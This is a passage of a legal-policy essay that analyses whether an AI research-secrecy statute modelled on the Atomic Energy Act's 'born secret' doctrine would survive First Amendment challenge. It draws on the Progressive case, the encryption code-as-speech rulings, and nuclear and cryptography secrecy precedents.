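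The litigation also improved Morland's understanding of the bomb. He noticed that the government cared about the errors in his draft, and he began to list possible corrections. Someone anonymously mailed him a relevant newspaper clipping from a naval laboratory. He learned more from the library report, from Hansen and from censored court papers that he read after the case ended. In December the magazine printed a full page of his corrections. This is a defendant's account, but the corrections are in print, and they undermine Warren's finding that the original article was accurate.

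The government had meanwhile created new secrets by arguing its case. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a 1979 newspaper report, quotes the government's motion to end the case. In it, Justice Department lawyers said that some of their own confidential filings were more sensitive than Morland's article, and asked the court to keep those filings safe.

Mark and Scher describe a similar problem in criminal cases, where prosecutors may have to declassify secrets to prove that someone disclosed them. As a result, prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, and officials usually deal with leaks administratively. Even Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents, including nuclear weapons data, to Israel, faced charges under the espionage laws instead of the Atomic Energy Act.

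### Competing readings

Critics argue that the government could not defend the doctrine to the end. Morland made this argument in "Born Secret", an essay in the same issue of the Cardozo Law Review. He compared the doctrine to a permanent gag order on nuclear ideas and called it the only part of American law under which discussing already public information can be illegal. He also recalled that many analysts had expected the Supreme Court to strike it down.

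His description of the law is too sweeping, since an outsider who communicates the information commits an offence only if they have the required intent or reason to believe. His memory of the predictions is also selective. In 1979 much of the press expected the magazine to lose and feared that a defeat would weaken press freedom. The Washington Post called the case "a real First Amendment loser" and urged the editors to forget about publishing.

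Supporters of the doctrine point out that the government won every contested ruling. Warren granted the restraining order and the injunction, then refused to lift the injunction after the discovery at Los Alamos. Congressional committees later held hearings on the doctrine, but Congress left it in the Act. Richard Parker (2009), a scholar of free speech, argues in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for future court decisions on classification.

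The constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel had helped this side years earlier. When he argued the Pentagon Papers case for the New York Times, a court asked him whether any prior restraint could be justified, and he said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, likewise told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

Parker is right that a later judge may cite Warren, but no judge has to follow him. To grant a preliminary injunction, Warren needed to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win at trial, and no trial took place. He also did not examine whether Congress may make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment she has them. Two officials had read the article and identified the secret passages before the government sued, so he was reviewing their judgement as well as the Act's definition.

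It is also hard to tell whether publication caused the harm the government predicted. The article and its corrections have been public since 1979, and experts dispute whether any additional country has built a hydrogen bomb since then. The lack of a clear case counts slightly against the government's forecast, although a country that used the article would have had strong reason to hide it.

The case supports a narrow new statute more than a broad one. Warren upheld the Act only as it applied to the design of what he called the most destructive weapon in history, and his comparison of risks depended on that fact. A judge who was less certain of the danger, as one might be with an AI technique, could apply the same reasoning and still refuse an injunction.

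## Whether an AI statute would survive a First Amendment challenge

An AI statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. Courts have treated scientific papers and readable computer code as speech, and the government has almost never met the test for stopping someone from publishing. A narrower statute would have a better chance, but each change that helped it in court would also leave some techniques uncovered.

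The private laboratory that learned to train frontier models for a tenth of the usual cost would make a strong plaintiff. It has no government contract, has seen no government secrets and wants to publish. It could sue before publishing, without risking prosecution. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court decided a case brought by an advocacy group that planned to help two terrorist organisations but had not been charged. If the statute also required researchers to get permission to publish, the laboratory could challenge the whole permission scheme without first applying for permission.

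### Is an AI technique speech?

The laboratory could publish its technique in a paper or as source code, the human-readable text of a program. It could also release a model's weights, which might partly reveal the technique used to train it.

The best-known ruling on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence even for his academic paper. After he sued, it exempted the paper but not the code. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one.

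In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but the majority answered that a practical function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. The majority also had "no doubt" that requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint. The laboratory's case is similar because AI papers are full of equations.

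The opinion has no binding force, even in the western states, because the court withdrew it on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. Mark and Scher wrongly state that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court and that Snuffle was a tool for finding security flaws.

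The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech but did not decide whether it did here. It sent the case back to be reconsidered under the relaxed rules.

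The government did better in the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Courts call such a law content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial connection to an important government interest. Mark and Scher list similar government victories, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors and restrictions on code for 3D-printed guns.

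These cases would help the government restrict some AI code, such as a chip-level optimisation that anyone can run without understanding it, but they would help much less with papers. A paper on training methods does harm only if somebody reads it and learns from it, so a law against publishing it would target the ideas themselves.

Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is the least settled question. Mark and Scher argue that it probably does not, because nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one and the numbers instruct a machine instead of a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle, the program at issue, did not involve any, although Mark and Scher say the court held that object code is not speech. Their comparison is sensible, but no appeals court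 has endorsed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that developing and operating a language model involves many expressive choices.

The First Amendment therefore protects papers most and model weights least, which makes a statute restricting techniques harder to defend. A statute meant to stop dangerous AI from being built could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting large training runs, because running a cluster of chips is mostly conduct, while explaining how to run one is speech. Mark and Scher add that research inside a company may receive less protection than academic research. That would help the government against a company that keeps its commercial methods secret, but less against a laboratory that wants to publish its findings.

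### Is the rule a prior restraint?

Whether an AI statute would survive a First Amendment challenge depends on how the government enforces it. The Atomic Energy Act provides for injunctions and criminal penalties, and an AI statute might also require researchers to have papers cleared before publication.

| Method of enforcement | How a court would probably treat it | What the government would need |
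|---|---|---|
| An injunction against a particular paper | Classic prior restraint | Proof that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| A duty to obtain clearance before publishing | Licensing scheme, also a prior restraint | Clear standards and fast court review, and probably the same proof of harm for each paper it blocks |
| A criminal penalty after publication | Punishment after the fact | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

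Mark and Scher give the fullest argument about the first row. Starting from the courts' long protection of academic freedom, they conclude that the First Amendment covers AI research in universities and probably in companies. Labelling research as classified does not by itself restrain anyone. In the Pentagon Papers case, the documents were already classified when the New York Times obtained them, and the restraint came only when the government asked a court to stop publication. An AI secrecy law would likewise need enforcement, and enforcement before publication would be a classic prior restraint.

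Courts presume that prior restraints on publication are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent them, but it allowed a narrow wartime exception, which Judge Warren later used against The Progressive. Mark and Scher infer that a general appeal to national security is not enough. The government would have to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. When the government restrained nuclear research, it could point to what the atomic bomb had done, but in September 2025 it had no comparable evidence about AI. Defending an AI secrecy law might therefore depend on persuading a court that the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, meets this test. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to include provisions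 in the statute that would justify a restraint.

Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls research classification a sound policy, so its doubts about the policy's legality are a concession. But the paper does not represent an expert consensus. In it, the institute that supervised the project describes the paper as mainly Mark's work, outside the institute team's expertise, and a starting point for others.

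They wrongly attribute the words about direct and immediate damage to the Supreme Court's unsigned majority opinion, which said only that the government had not met its burden. As the Ninth Circuit noted, the words come from Justice Stewart's concurrence, which Justice White joined. This correction helps the government. White also wrote separately that the government had not met its burden, at least without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" for a restraint. An AI statute with an injunction clause would supply the express authorisation, so the remaining dispute would be whether it was appropriately limited. Justice Brennan was stricter and wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship at sea.

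A clearance requirement raises a separate problem, which is how much discretion it gives officials. The export rules in Bernstein's case let officials refuse a licence whenever publication might conflict with national security or foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit said this limit on their discretion was little better than no limit at all, and noted that some cryptographers were already censoring themselves. An AI agency that cleared papers under the Atomic Energy Act's "undue risk" test would be open to the same objection. A voluntary review like the one cryptographers once tried would largely avoid it.

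### Could the government prove the danger?

Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction". By late 2026 the U.S. government could offer much better evidence of what AI models can do, such as the British government's hacking tests. Developers' statements would also help the U.S. government's case. According to a June 2026 EFF article, Anthropic at first said Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and its chief executive called for a pause in AI development.

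This evidence would make it harder for a judge to dismiss the danger as speculation. But it shows only that AI is capable of causing harm, while the evidence about nuclear weapons in 1946 included two destroyed cities. Mark and Scher's remark therefore still holds if "destruction" means a catastrophe on that scale, but it understates what the government could now prove.

EFF argued that finding software flaws was hardly new for a language model and that rivals were already catching up with Mythos. The first point underrates how much the models had improved, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the British tests strongly supported the second. The laboratory's lawyers would use those results to argue that the danger would arise anyway and that silencing their client would prevent very little. They would also point out that Commerce soon lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

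Evidence about models also doesn't show how dangerous a technique is. Before the laboratory's paper could cause a disaster, a hostile group would have to obtain the chips and staff to use the technique, train a model more dangerous than any it could already get, attack somebody with that model, and succeed on a large scale. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of disaster would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. That would be a terrible risk, but it would not mean that publication would "surely" cause a disaster, and the months needed to train the model make it hard to call the harm immediate.

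Judge Warren avoided this difficulty by comparing the possible harms without estimating their likelihood. A later judge might do the same if the government convinced her that human extinction was at stake. But the evidence for extinction risk is the least tested, and Mark and Scher accept that loss of control over AI may be too abstract for some courts. If the government instead argued that secrecy would preserve a lead over China, a judge would readily believe that Chinese companies would use the technique, but might not regard the loss of a few months' lead as irreparable damage.

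The government would have its strongest case against a paper that could lead to harm much more directly. Suppose a researcher found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and tests showed that the model would then give reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus. People could use the method without a new data centre, and no one could recall it once it was public. A court might uphold an injunction against that paper, so a definition based on such cases would be easier to defend than one covering everything that makes frontier AI more efficient.

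### A criminal ban in place of an injunction

Congress could omit the injunction clause and punish people only after they publish. The Supreme Court has defined prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders that forbid speech in advance, so a purely criminal statute would probably not have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Justice White wrote in that case that he could uphold convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. The government's burden would be easier to meet, though a researcher could still face ten years in prison.

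The statute would still face strict scrutiny because it would be content-based, meaning that it would single out speech by its subject. The government could probably show a compelling interest in preventing AI-assisted attacks, but narrow tailoring would be harder to show. Mark and Scher explain that a law must not restrict much more speech than its purpose requires, or so little speech that it fails to serve that purpose. They add that the Supreme Court does not demand perfect tailoring.

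A broad AI statute could fail because it would forbid papers on much harmless engineering, yet leave rivals free to learn similar techniques from Chinese papers and American products. A laboratory challenging the statute would argue that it should not have to keep secret what anyone can read in a Chinese paper.

*Holder* is the government's best precedent. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups how to use international law and resolve disputes peacefully. The Court accepted that a ban on "material support" restricted this speech but upheld it because even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence. Mark and Scher stress that the government did not have to prove that either group was planning an imminent attack. They use the case to defend limits on releasing models, and reason that it is a closer analogy for helping people make biological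 weapons than for a loss of control over AI.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is less helpful to defenders of an AI secrecy statute than some accounts suggest. The Court upheld the ban on material support only for speech coordinated with, or directed to, groups that the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations, and emphasised that people could still speak independently. A researcher who posts a paper publicly is an independent speaker. *Holder* would support a law against training engineers at a named Chinese military laboratory, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on publication.

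### Vagueness and scienter

A criminal law must make clear to ordinary people what it forbids and must not let officials decide case by case whom to punish. Courts apply these requirements more strictly when the law affects speech. A statute that defined AI techniques by their function would therefore be more vulnerable to challenge than one that listed fields by name, because a researcher can check a list before publishing.

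The government would reply that the scienter requirement cures the vagueness. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase about information "relating to the national defense" partly because a defendant had to intend or have reason to believe the information would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The Court read this as requiring bad faith. The Atomic Energy Act uses similar words, so a drafter might assume they would also protect an AI statute.

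The Atomic Energy Act's intent and knowledge requirements would limit prosecutions less in an AI statute. Someone who reveals a bomb design has reason to expect military consequences, but almost any good AI paper will benefit a company in France, India or China. If commercial benefit counts as an advantage to a foreign nation, every researcher who publishes something useful would meet the knowledge requirement. A better clause would require the person to know that the statute covers the technique, and to intend or know that somebody will use it for a specified harm, such as a biological attack. Prosecutors would then have almost no case against a professor who ignores the secrecy rule because she thinks it foolish, though they would have a strong one against a spy.

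### How far judges would defer

Judges know less than intelligence agencies about foreign threats, so they often accept the government's predictions about them. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court gave substantial deference to Congress's judgement that China might use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans, although the government had not shown that China had done so.

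Government lawyers would find the TikTok ruling encouraging, but it concerned a different kind of law. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content-neutral because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app, so it applied intermediate scrutiny. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. A secrecy statute forbids speech because of its content, so it would face a much harder test even if a court gave the government the same deference.

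Judges treated the same security claim differently in two rulings about Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against one of the designations and the wider government ban, finding that Anthropic was probably being punished for publicly criticising the government's position. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

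Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, this time on the merits, which normally makes an appeal over a preliminary order pointless. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that she found no credible threat behind the designation and refused to give the government a national security "blank check". But Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech.

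The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 in Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the other law. By two votes to one, it rejected the retaliation claim and upheld the designation. The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

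The Washington ruling shows that some judges will accept a predicted danger from AI before any harm occurs. But the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and the government has more freedom to do that than to silence a private researcher. Lin's rulings suggest that if officials applied a secrecy statute to a company soon after it had criticised them, the company would have a retaliation claim even if the statute were valid.

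### Drafting choices

A statute with automatic secrecy, a broad definition and an injunction clause might have one chance in ten of surviving a First Amendment challenge. That figure is a rough judgement, because no court has decided a comparable case. Congress could improve the odds with five changes.

If the statute replaced automatic secrecy with official orders, a technique would become secret only when a senior official identified it in writing and explained the danger. Researchers would know exactly what they could not publish, and a court would have a specific decision to review. This would largely remove the vagueness problem and might raise the statute's chance of survival to one in five. But the government would lose control over discoveries it had not heard about, because a laboratory could post its paper before any official had read it, and an order would then come too late.

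An AI statute could put time limits on secrecy. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a licensing scheme to hold back speech only for a brief, specified period before a court decides. The export rules in Bernstein's case gave officials 90 days, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An AI statute could give officials two weeks to decide and make any secrecy order expire after six months unless a court renewed it. Most techniques would lose little protection, since secrecy would probably add only about half a year of delay anyway. The exception would be the rare discovery as important as the transformer, which might deserve secrecy for years. Time limits alone would help the statute only slightly, because even a short secrecy order restrains speech.

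**The statute could require prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the government.** *Freedman* also requires the censor to go to court and prove its case, whereas the rules in Bernstein's case barred judicial review of final decisions. Together with the first two changes, this one might raise the statute's chance of surviving to about one in three. The government would lose some cases, and it would have to show judges and cleared defence lawyers why a technique mattered, which would create the risk of leaks that The Progressive's case illustrated. These procedures would not make the underlying ban lawful, because the government would still have to prove direct and immediate harm, only sooner.

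An exemption for published work, including foreign papers, would give up little that the government could still protect. Courts have also been reluctant to punish people for using open sources. In 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aviation, because he had compiled them from lawfully available information. Exempting independent discoveries as well would raise the statute's chance of surviving above one in two, because the most sympathetic plaintiffs would have nothing to challenge. But it would abandon the central idea of a born-secret law. The statute would mostly cover stolen or leaked techniques, which trade-secret law already protects, and thieves would claim to have made the discovery themselves.

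**A rule only for companies that accept federal funds or access** would be the safest design, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. An AI company could make a similar promise in return for government computing power, classified threat reports or early contracts. Congress could not use a grant to control everything a company says, because the Court ruled in 2013 that funding conditions may not dictate speech outside the funded programme. Companies that declined the offer would remain free to publish, as would the university groups and non-profits that existing law does not reach. This design would therefore add the least to what the government can already do.

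## Earlier cases of secrecy imposed on private research

The government has also handled most private nuclear discoveries by making secrecy a condition of federal contracts and access. Officials have claimed the power to classify such work since 1947, but they have seldom used it on anyone who objected. They were able to impose secrecy on nuclear companies, which needed the government's permission or its business, but had much less success with cryptographers, who could work without either.

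The press cooperated early on. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed, according to Quist.

### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

In 1960 several American companies told the Atomic Energy Commission that they wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. A centrifuge plant might be small, cheap and easy to hide, but the Commission could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and the US government wanted American firms to win nuclear business abroad. Richard Hewlett, the Commission's historian, recounts this from its internal papers in an appendix to *The Government's Classification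 of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations.

The Commission first added centrifuges to its access permits. In return for seeing government data, a company had to share its technical results and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. In April 1961 the Commission extended these terms to centrifuge companies that did not want to see government secrets.

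By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were far ahead of the private firms, and its staff proposed to stop sharing government data with the firms. In the mid-to-late 1960s, Quist writes, the Commission asked four companies with permits to give up their private centrifuge research, and all four did. Companies that hoped for other nuclear work from the Commission probably saw little point in resisting, since they had not yet sold any centrifuges.

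The Energy Department still presumes that details of the critical steps in making nuclear material are Restricted Data, but the secrecy did not contain the technology. According to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the United States reached an understanding on centrifuge secrecy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960. This did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from stealing the designs, which later spread to Iran and North Korea. The Commission had earlier concluded that classification could hold back only the latest advances, so governments would also need controls on centrifuge exports and the uranium trade, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

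American industry also fell behind. Urenco, a British, German and Dutch company, built a large commercial business on centrifuges, while the US government abandoned its centrifuge project in 1986 in favour of lasers. Ending private research may have contributed, but the government had the best American data throughout and still chose lasers.

### The rule the Commission never issued

The Commission also tried to write a general rule for what it called "Private Restricted Data". Its staff relied on the words "all data" in the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which they read as including data produced privately. The Attorney General had accepted that reading in 1947 but suggested that Congress remove any doubt by adding "whatever the source of origin", which Congress never did.

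In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected that controlling private ideas was such a drastic step that Congress would have plainly authorized it if it had meant to. He argued that the Act's instruction to control Restricted Data was a statement of policy and gave the Commission no power over outsiders. Other sections required contractors and licensees to protect the data, which implied that the Commission could not bind anyone else. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, replied that Congress had written the Act in fear of losing the secret of the bomb, and that its information sections should be read together with that fear in mind. Hewlett thought that Parks had presented the rule more favorably without really refuting Barrett.

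The Justice Department eventually accepted a version of the rule without criminal penalties. When the Commission published it in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal support "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. Companies worried that they would have to give the Commission commercial secrets, which it had not always kept from their competitors.

The Commission's lawyers then narrowed the definitions to answer the charge of vagueness, but its staff complained that the narrower definitions left too many loopholes. A drafter choosing between the function and list definitions of an AI technique would face one of these two complaints. The lawyers also considered requiring each company to sign a contract that involved no money. The general counsel called a compulsory contract "very unorthodox" and warned that bargaining case by case might treat companies unequally. In January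 1969, after five years of work, the Commission put the rule aside.

### KMS and laser fusion

Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, told the Commission that it was studying how to heat pellets of fusion fuel with short, powerful laser pulses. The company wanted a source of energy, but the same physics could help design hydrogen bombs. Because it had no rule for private discoveries, the Commission went back to the no-cost contracts it had used in the 1950s. KMS could continue only if it accepted the government's controls on what it disclosed.

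The company's subsidiary KMS Fusion produced neutrons from a laser-driven pellet in 1974, a first for a private laboratory, and later depended heavily on government contracts. The secrecy therefore did not end its research, but it tied the company to the agency that was also its main competitor. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Energy Department, recalled that officials had considered some of the company's technology classified in the early 1970s (Secrecy News). The field was still sensitive in 1979 or 1980, when two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote a memo about declassifying the government's fusion programme and the department classified the memo.

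### SILEX and the present rule

The Energy Department adopted a rule on classifying private discoveries in 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the idea of classifying them at all. It first used the rule in June 2001, on SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing SILEX since 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, had bought rights to it in 1996. The department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a short public notice that does not identify the secret elements. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that the owners did not contest the classification, and that an official described the classification process as "non-adversarial".

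The project continued after it was classified. USEC's support ended in 2002, but Silex later licensed the process to General Electric, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. Regulators then licensed General Electric and Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina, over the objections of arms control groups (FAS). Laser enrichment has been slow to reach the market. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* still presents it as a coming technology that needs the department's support. Poor economics and hard engineering could explain the delay as easily as secrecy. The secrecy is also incomplete, since a later paper from the Los Alamos laboratory described the process in some new detail (FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*).

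The current version of the rule, 10 CFR Part 1045, appears in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). It covers anyone who generates information with "the potential to be" Restricted Data. An engineer who invented a new enrichment step in her garage would have to work through it roughly as follows:

1. **Presumptions.** The department presumes that mathematics and basic physics are unclassified, but that the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. Her invention probably falls on the wrong side.
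2. **The waiting period.** New information within the Act's definition counts as classified until the department decides, so she should not publish in the meantime.
3. **The test.** Officials ask whether release would pose an undue risk, and weigh that against benefits such as economic growth. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they may not classify. They also may not classify to restrain competition.
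4. **The decision.** Because her work is private, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it. The department must then announce the decision without having to reveal any details.

The section on private information sets no deadline for the decision and provides no hearing or payment. It is also unclear whether the engineer must report her invention. The duty to submit documents for review falls on people "with access to" Restricted Data, which, read literally, could include someone who has just created it. The Commission had been more explicit in 1972, when it instructed "any person" who demonstrated a way of separating isotopes to notify it.

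Nobody outside the government knows how many such cases there have been. Secrecy News described SILEX as unique, then issued a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the Department of Energy's director of classification, mentioned another laser process. He also said that officials had a long history of approaching private researchers whose work might need review. A researcher who quietly dropped a project after being approached would not appear in any public record.

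### Cryptography from 1977 to 1982

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is a closer precedent for AI. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely the work of governments, and in the United States of the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign communications and protects American ones. Then companies began to need encryption for computer data, and university researchers began publishing new methods.

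In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already checked and found no directive that covered research. The officials said they "would have to get a law passed".

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that published cryptography research. He warned that scientists who discussed their work in the field could be prosecuted under the export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the institute. Researchers still presented their papers at a conference that autumn.

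The export laws were a weak basis for the threat. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing privately developed ideas. It said a review before publication might be lawful if the government provided precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The government kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee published it in 1980, so for nearly two years researchers faced rules that the government's own lawyers considered invalid.

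The NSA next turned to secrecy orders on patent applications. In April 1978 it obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device with public research money. It obtained another against Carl Nicolai and three co-inventors, who had designed a scrambler for radio conversations.

The NSA withdrew Davida's order within weeks, after his university and the press complained. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in open literature. Middle managers had approved it, and the agency had no procedure for challenging their decisions. Inman had personally approved the Nicolai order after his reviewers disagreed, reasoning that "we should err on the side of national security". The agency also withdrew that order before the end of the year.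 By March 1980 it had only seven secrecy orders in force, all from 1967 or earlier.

### Inman's proposal

In October 1978 Inman gave Science magazine the first press interview by any NSA director. The magazine reported that he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's power over private nuclear research. He gave his reasons in a speech three months later. The agency could read some foreign messages only because other governments used weak codes, he said, and they might learn to use better ones from American research. He also warned that academics might publish principles that the government's own code machines relied on.

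Inman's proposal was more cautious than the Atomic Energy Act. He said that any restriction on publishing should meet several conditions:

- It should cover only a central core of critical information.
- The rules should be as clear as possible without giving secrets away.
- The government should bear the burden of proof and obtain the approval of a court, perhaps a special one with security precautions.
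- Anyone who lost money because of the restriction should receive full and prompt compensation.

Inman, who headed an intelligence agency and wanted more control, proposed conditions that meet several of the constitutional objections to a broad AI statute. A law with those conditions would have given courts a much larger role than the nuclear system does.

Inman told the subcommittee that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had led to the loss of vital information, but he could not discuss them in public, which made the evidence for his case harder to judge. He also testified that researchers outside government had not yet produced any ideas that were new to it. His colleagues worried more about what those researchers might discover in the next ten years.

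### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response to Inman's call for a dialogue. The group first met in March 1980, and its members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The agency wanted to explore a system, preferably voluntary, like the one for Restricted Data. Its general counsel asked the other members to accept provisionally, and on faith, that open cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. In May the group voted seven to one to consider some form of prior restraint, without committing to recommend it.

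By October it had drafted a plan under which authors would send papers on a narrowly defined range of subjects to the NSA before publishing them. If the agency objected and the author disagreed, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether to seek a restraint. The director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would appoint the other three from outside government.

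The group endorsed voluntary review in its final report of February 1981, over Davida's dissent. Some authors submitted papers over the next few years, but the practice gradually lapsed. Authors faced no penalty for ignoring the NSA, and they risked delay while rivals published if they cooperated. Review gave the NSA an early look at some American papers, but it could not keep a discovery secret if a single researcher declined to take part.

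The NSA could also offer researchers money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, that it would fund only part of his proposed research. A day later Inman called to say that the NSA would pay for the rest. Adleman said he would not accept the NSA's money in the current climate, because he feared the agency might later try to classify his results.

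### Why Congress passed no law

In December 1980, after a nine-month study, the House Committee on Government Operations reported that it had found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were already born secret. It warned, however, that they might become so through regulations or agreements while Congress did nothing. It also thought the NSA's efforts raised enormous constitutional questions.

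Those doubts were one reason no born-secret law for cryptography followed. The NSA's own ambivalence was probably more important. Inman wanted more power, yet he told the subcommittee that policing ideas would be "extraordinarily difficult" and that no scheme would work unless the researchers had agreed to it. The NSA was therefore unlikely to push a compulsory bill through Congress, particularly when the study group seemed about to produce a voluntary scheme.

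Davida testified that theory and application often differ very little in computer science, because a programmer with a microprocessor can turn a published procedure into a working device almost overnight. A law that covered only dangerous applications would therefore leave out the papers they were based on, while covering the theory would mean applying the law to ordinary mathematics.

Businesses also needed good encryption. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, now protects online payments and private messages, but in 1980 it was still years from wide commercial use. Officials with Inman's proposed powers would have had to weigh an already visible loss of intelligence against commercial benefits that nobody could yet measure, and they might well have chosen wrongly. The government kept control of encryption exports for another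 two decades, until commercial pressure and lawsuits such as Bernstein's led it to relax the rules.

Congress did not relax the nuclear law either. Representative Paul McCloskey introduced a bill, which did not become law, that would have let private citizens use lawfully published nuclear data and anything they derived from it, and would have punished them only if they specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

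### The lattice results of November 2026

The same field recently provided a test of disclosure without a secrecy law. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. With the attack, a quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible.

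A panel of outside cryptographers assessed Anthropic's work in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two lattice systems that the US government has adopted as standards. It expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. The assessment dates from the same month as Anthropic's papers, which suggests that Anthropic gave the panel the papers in advance.

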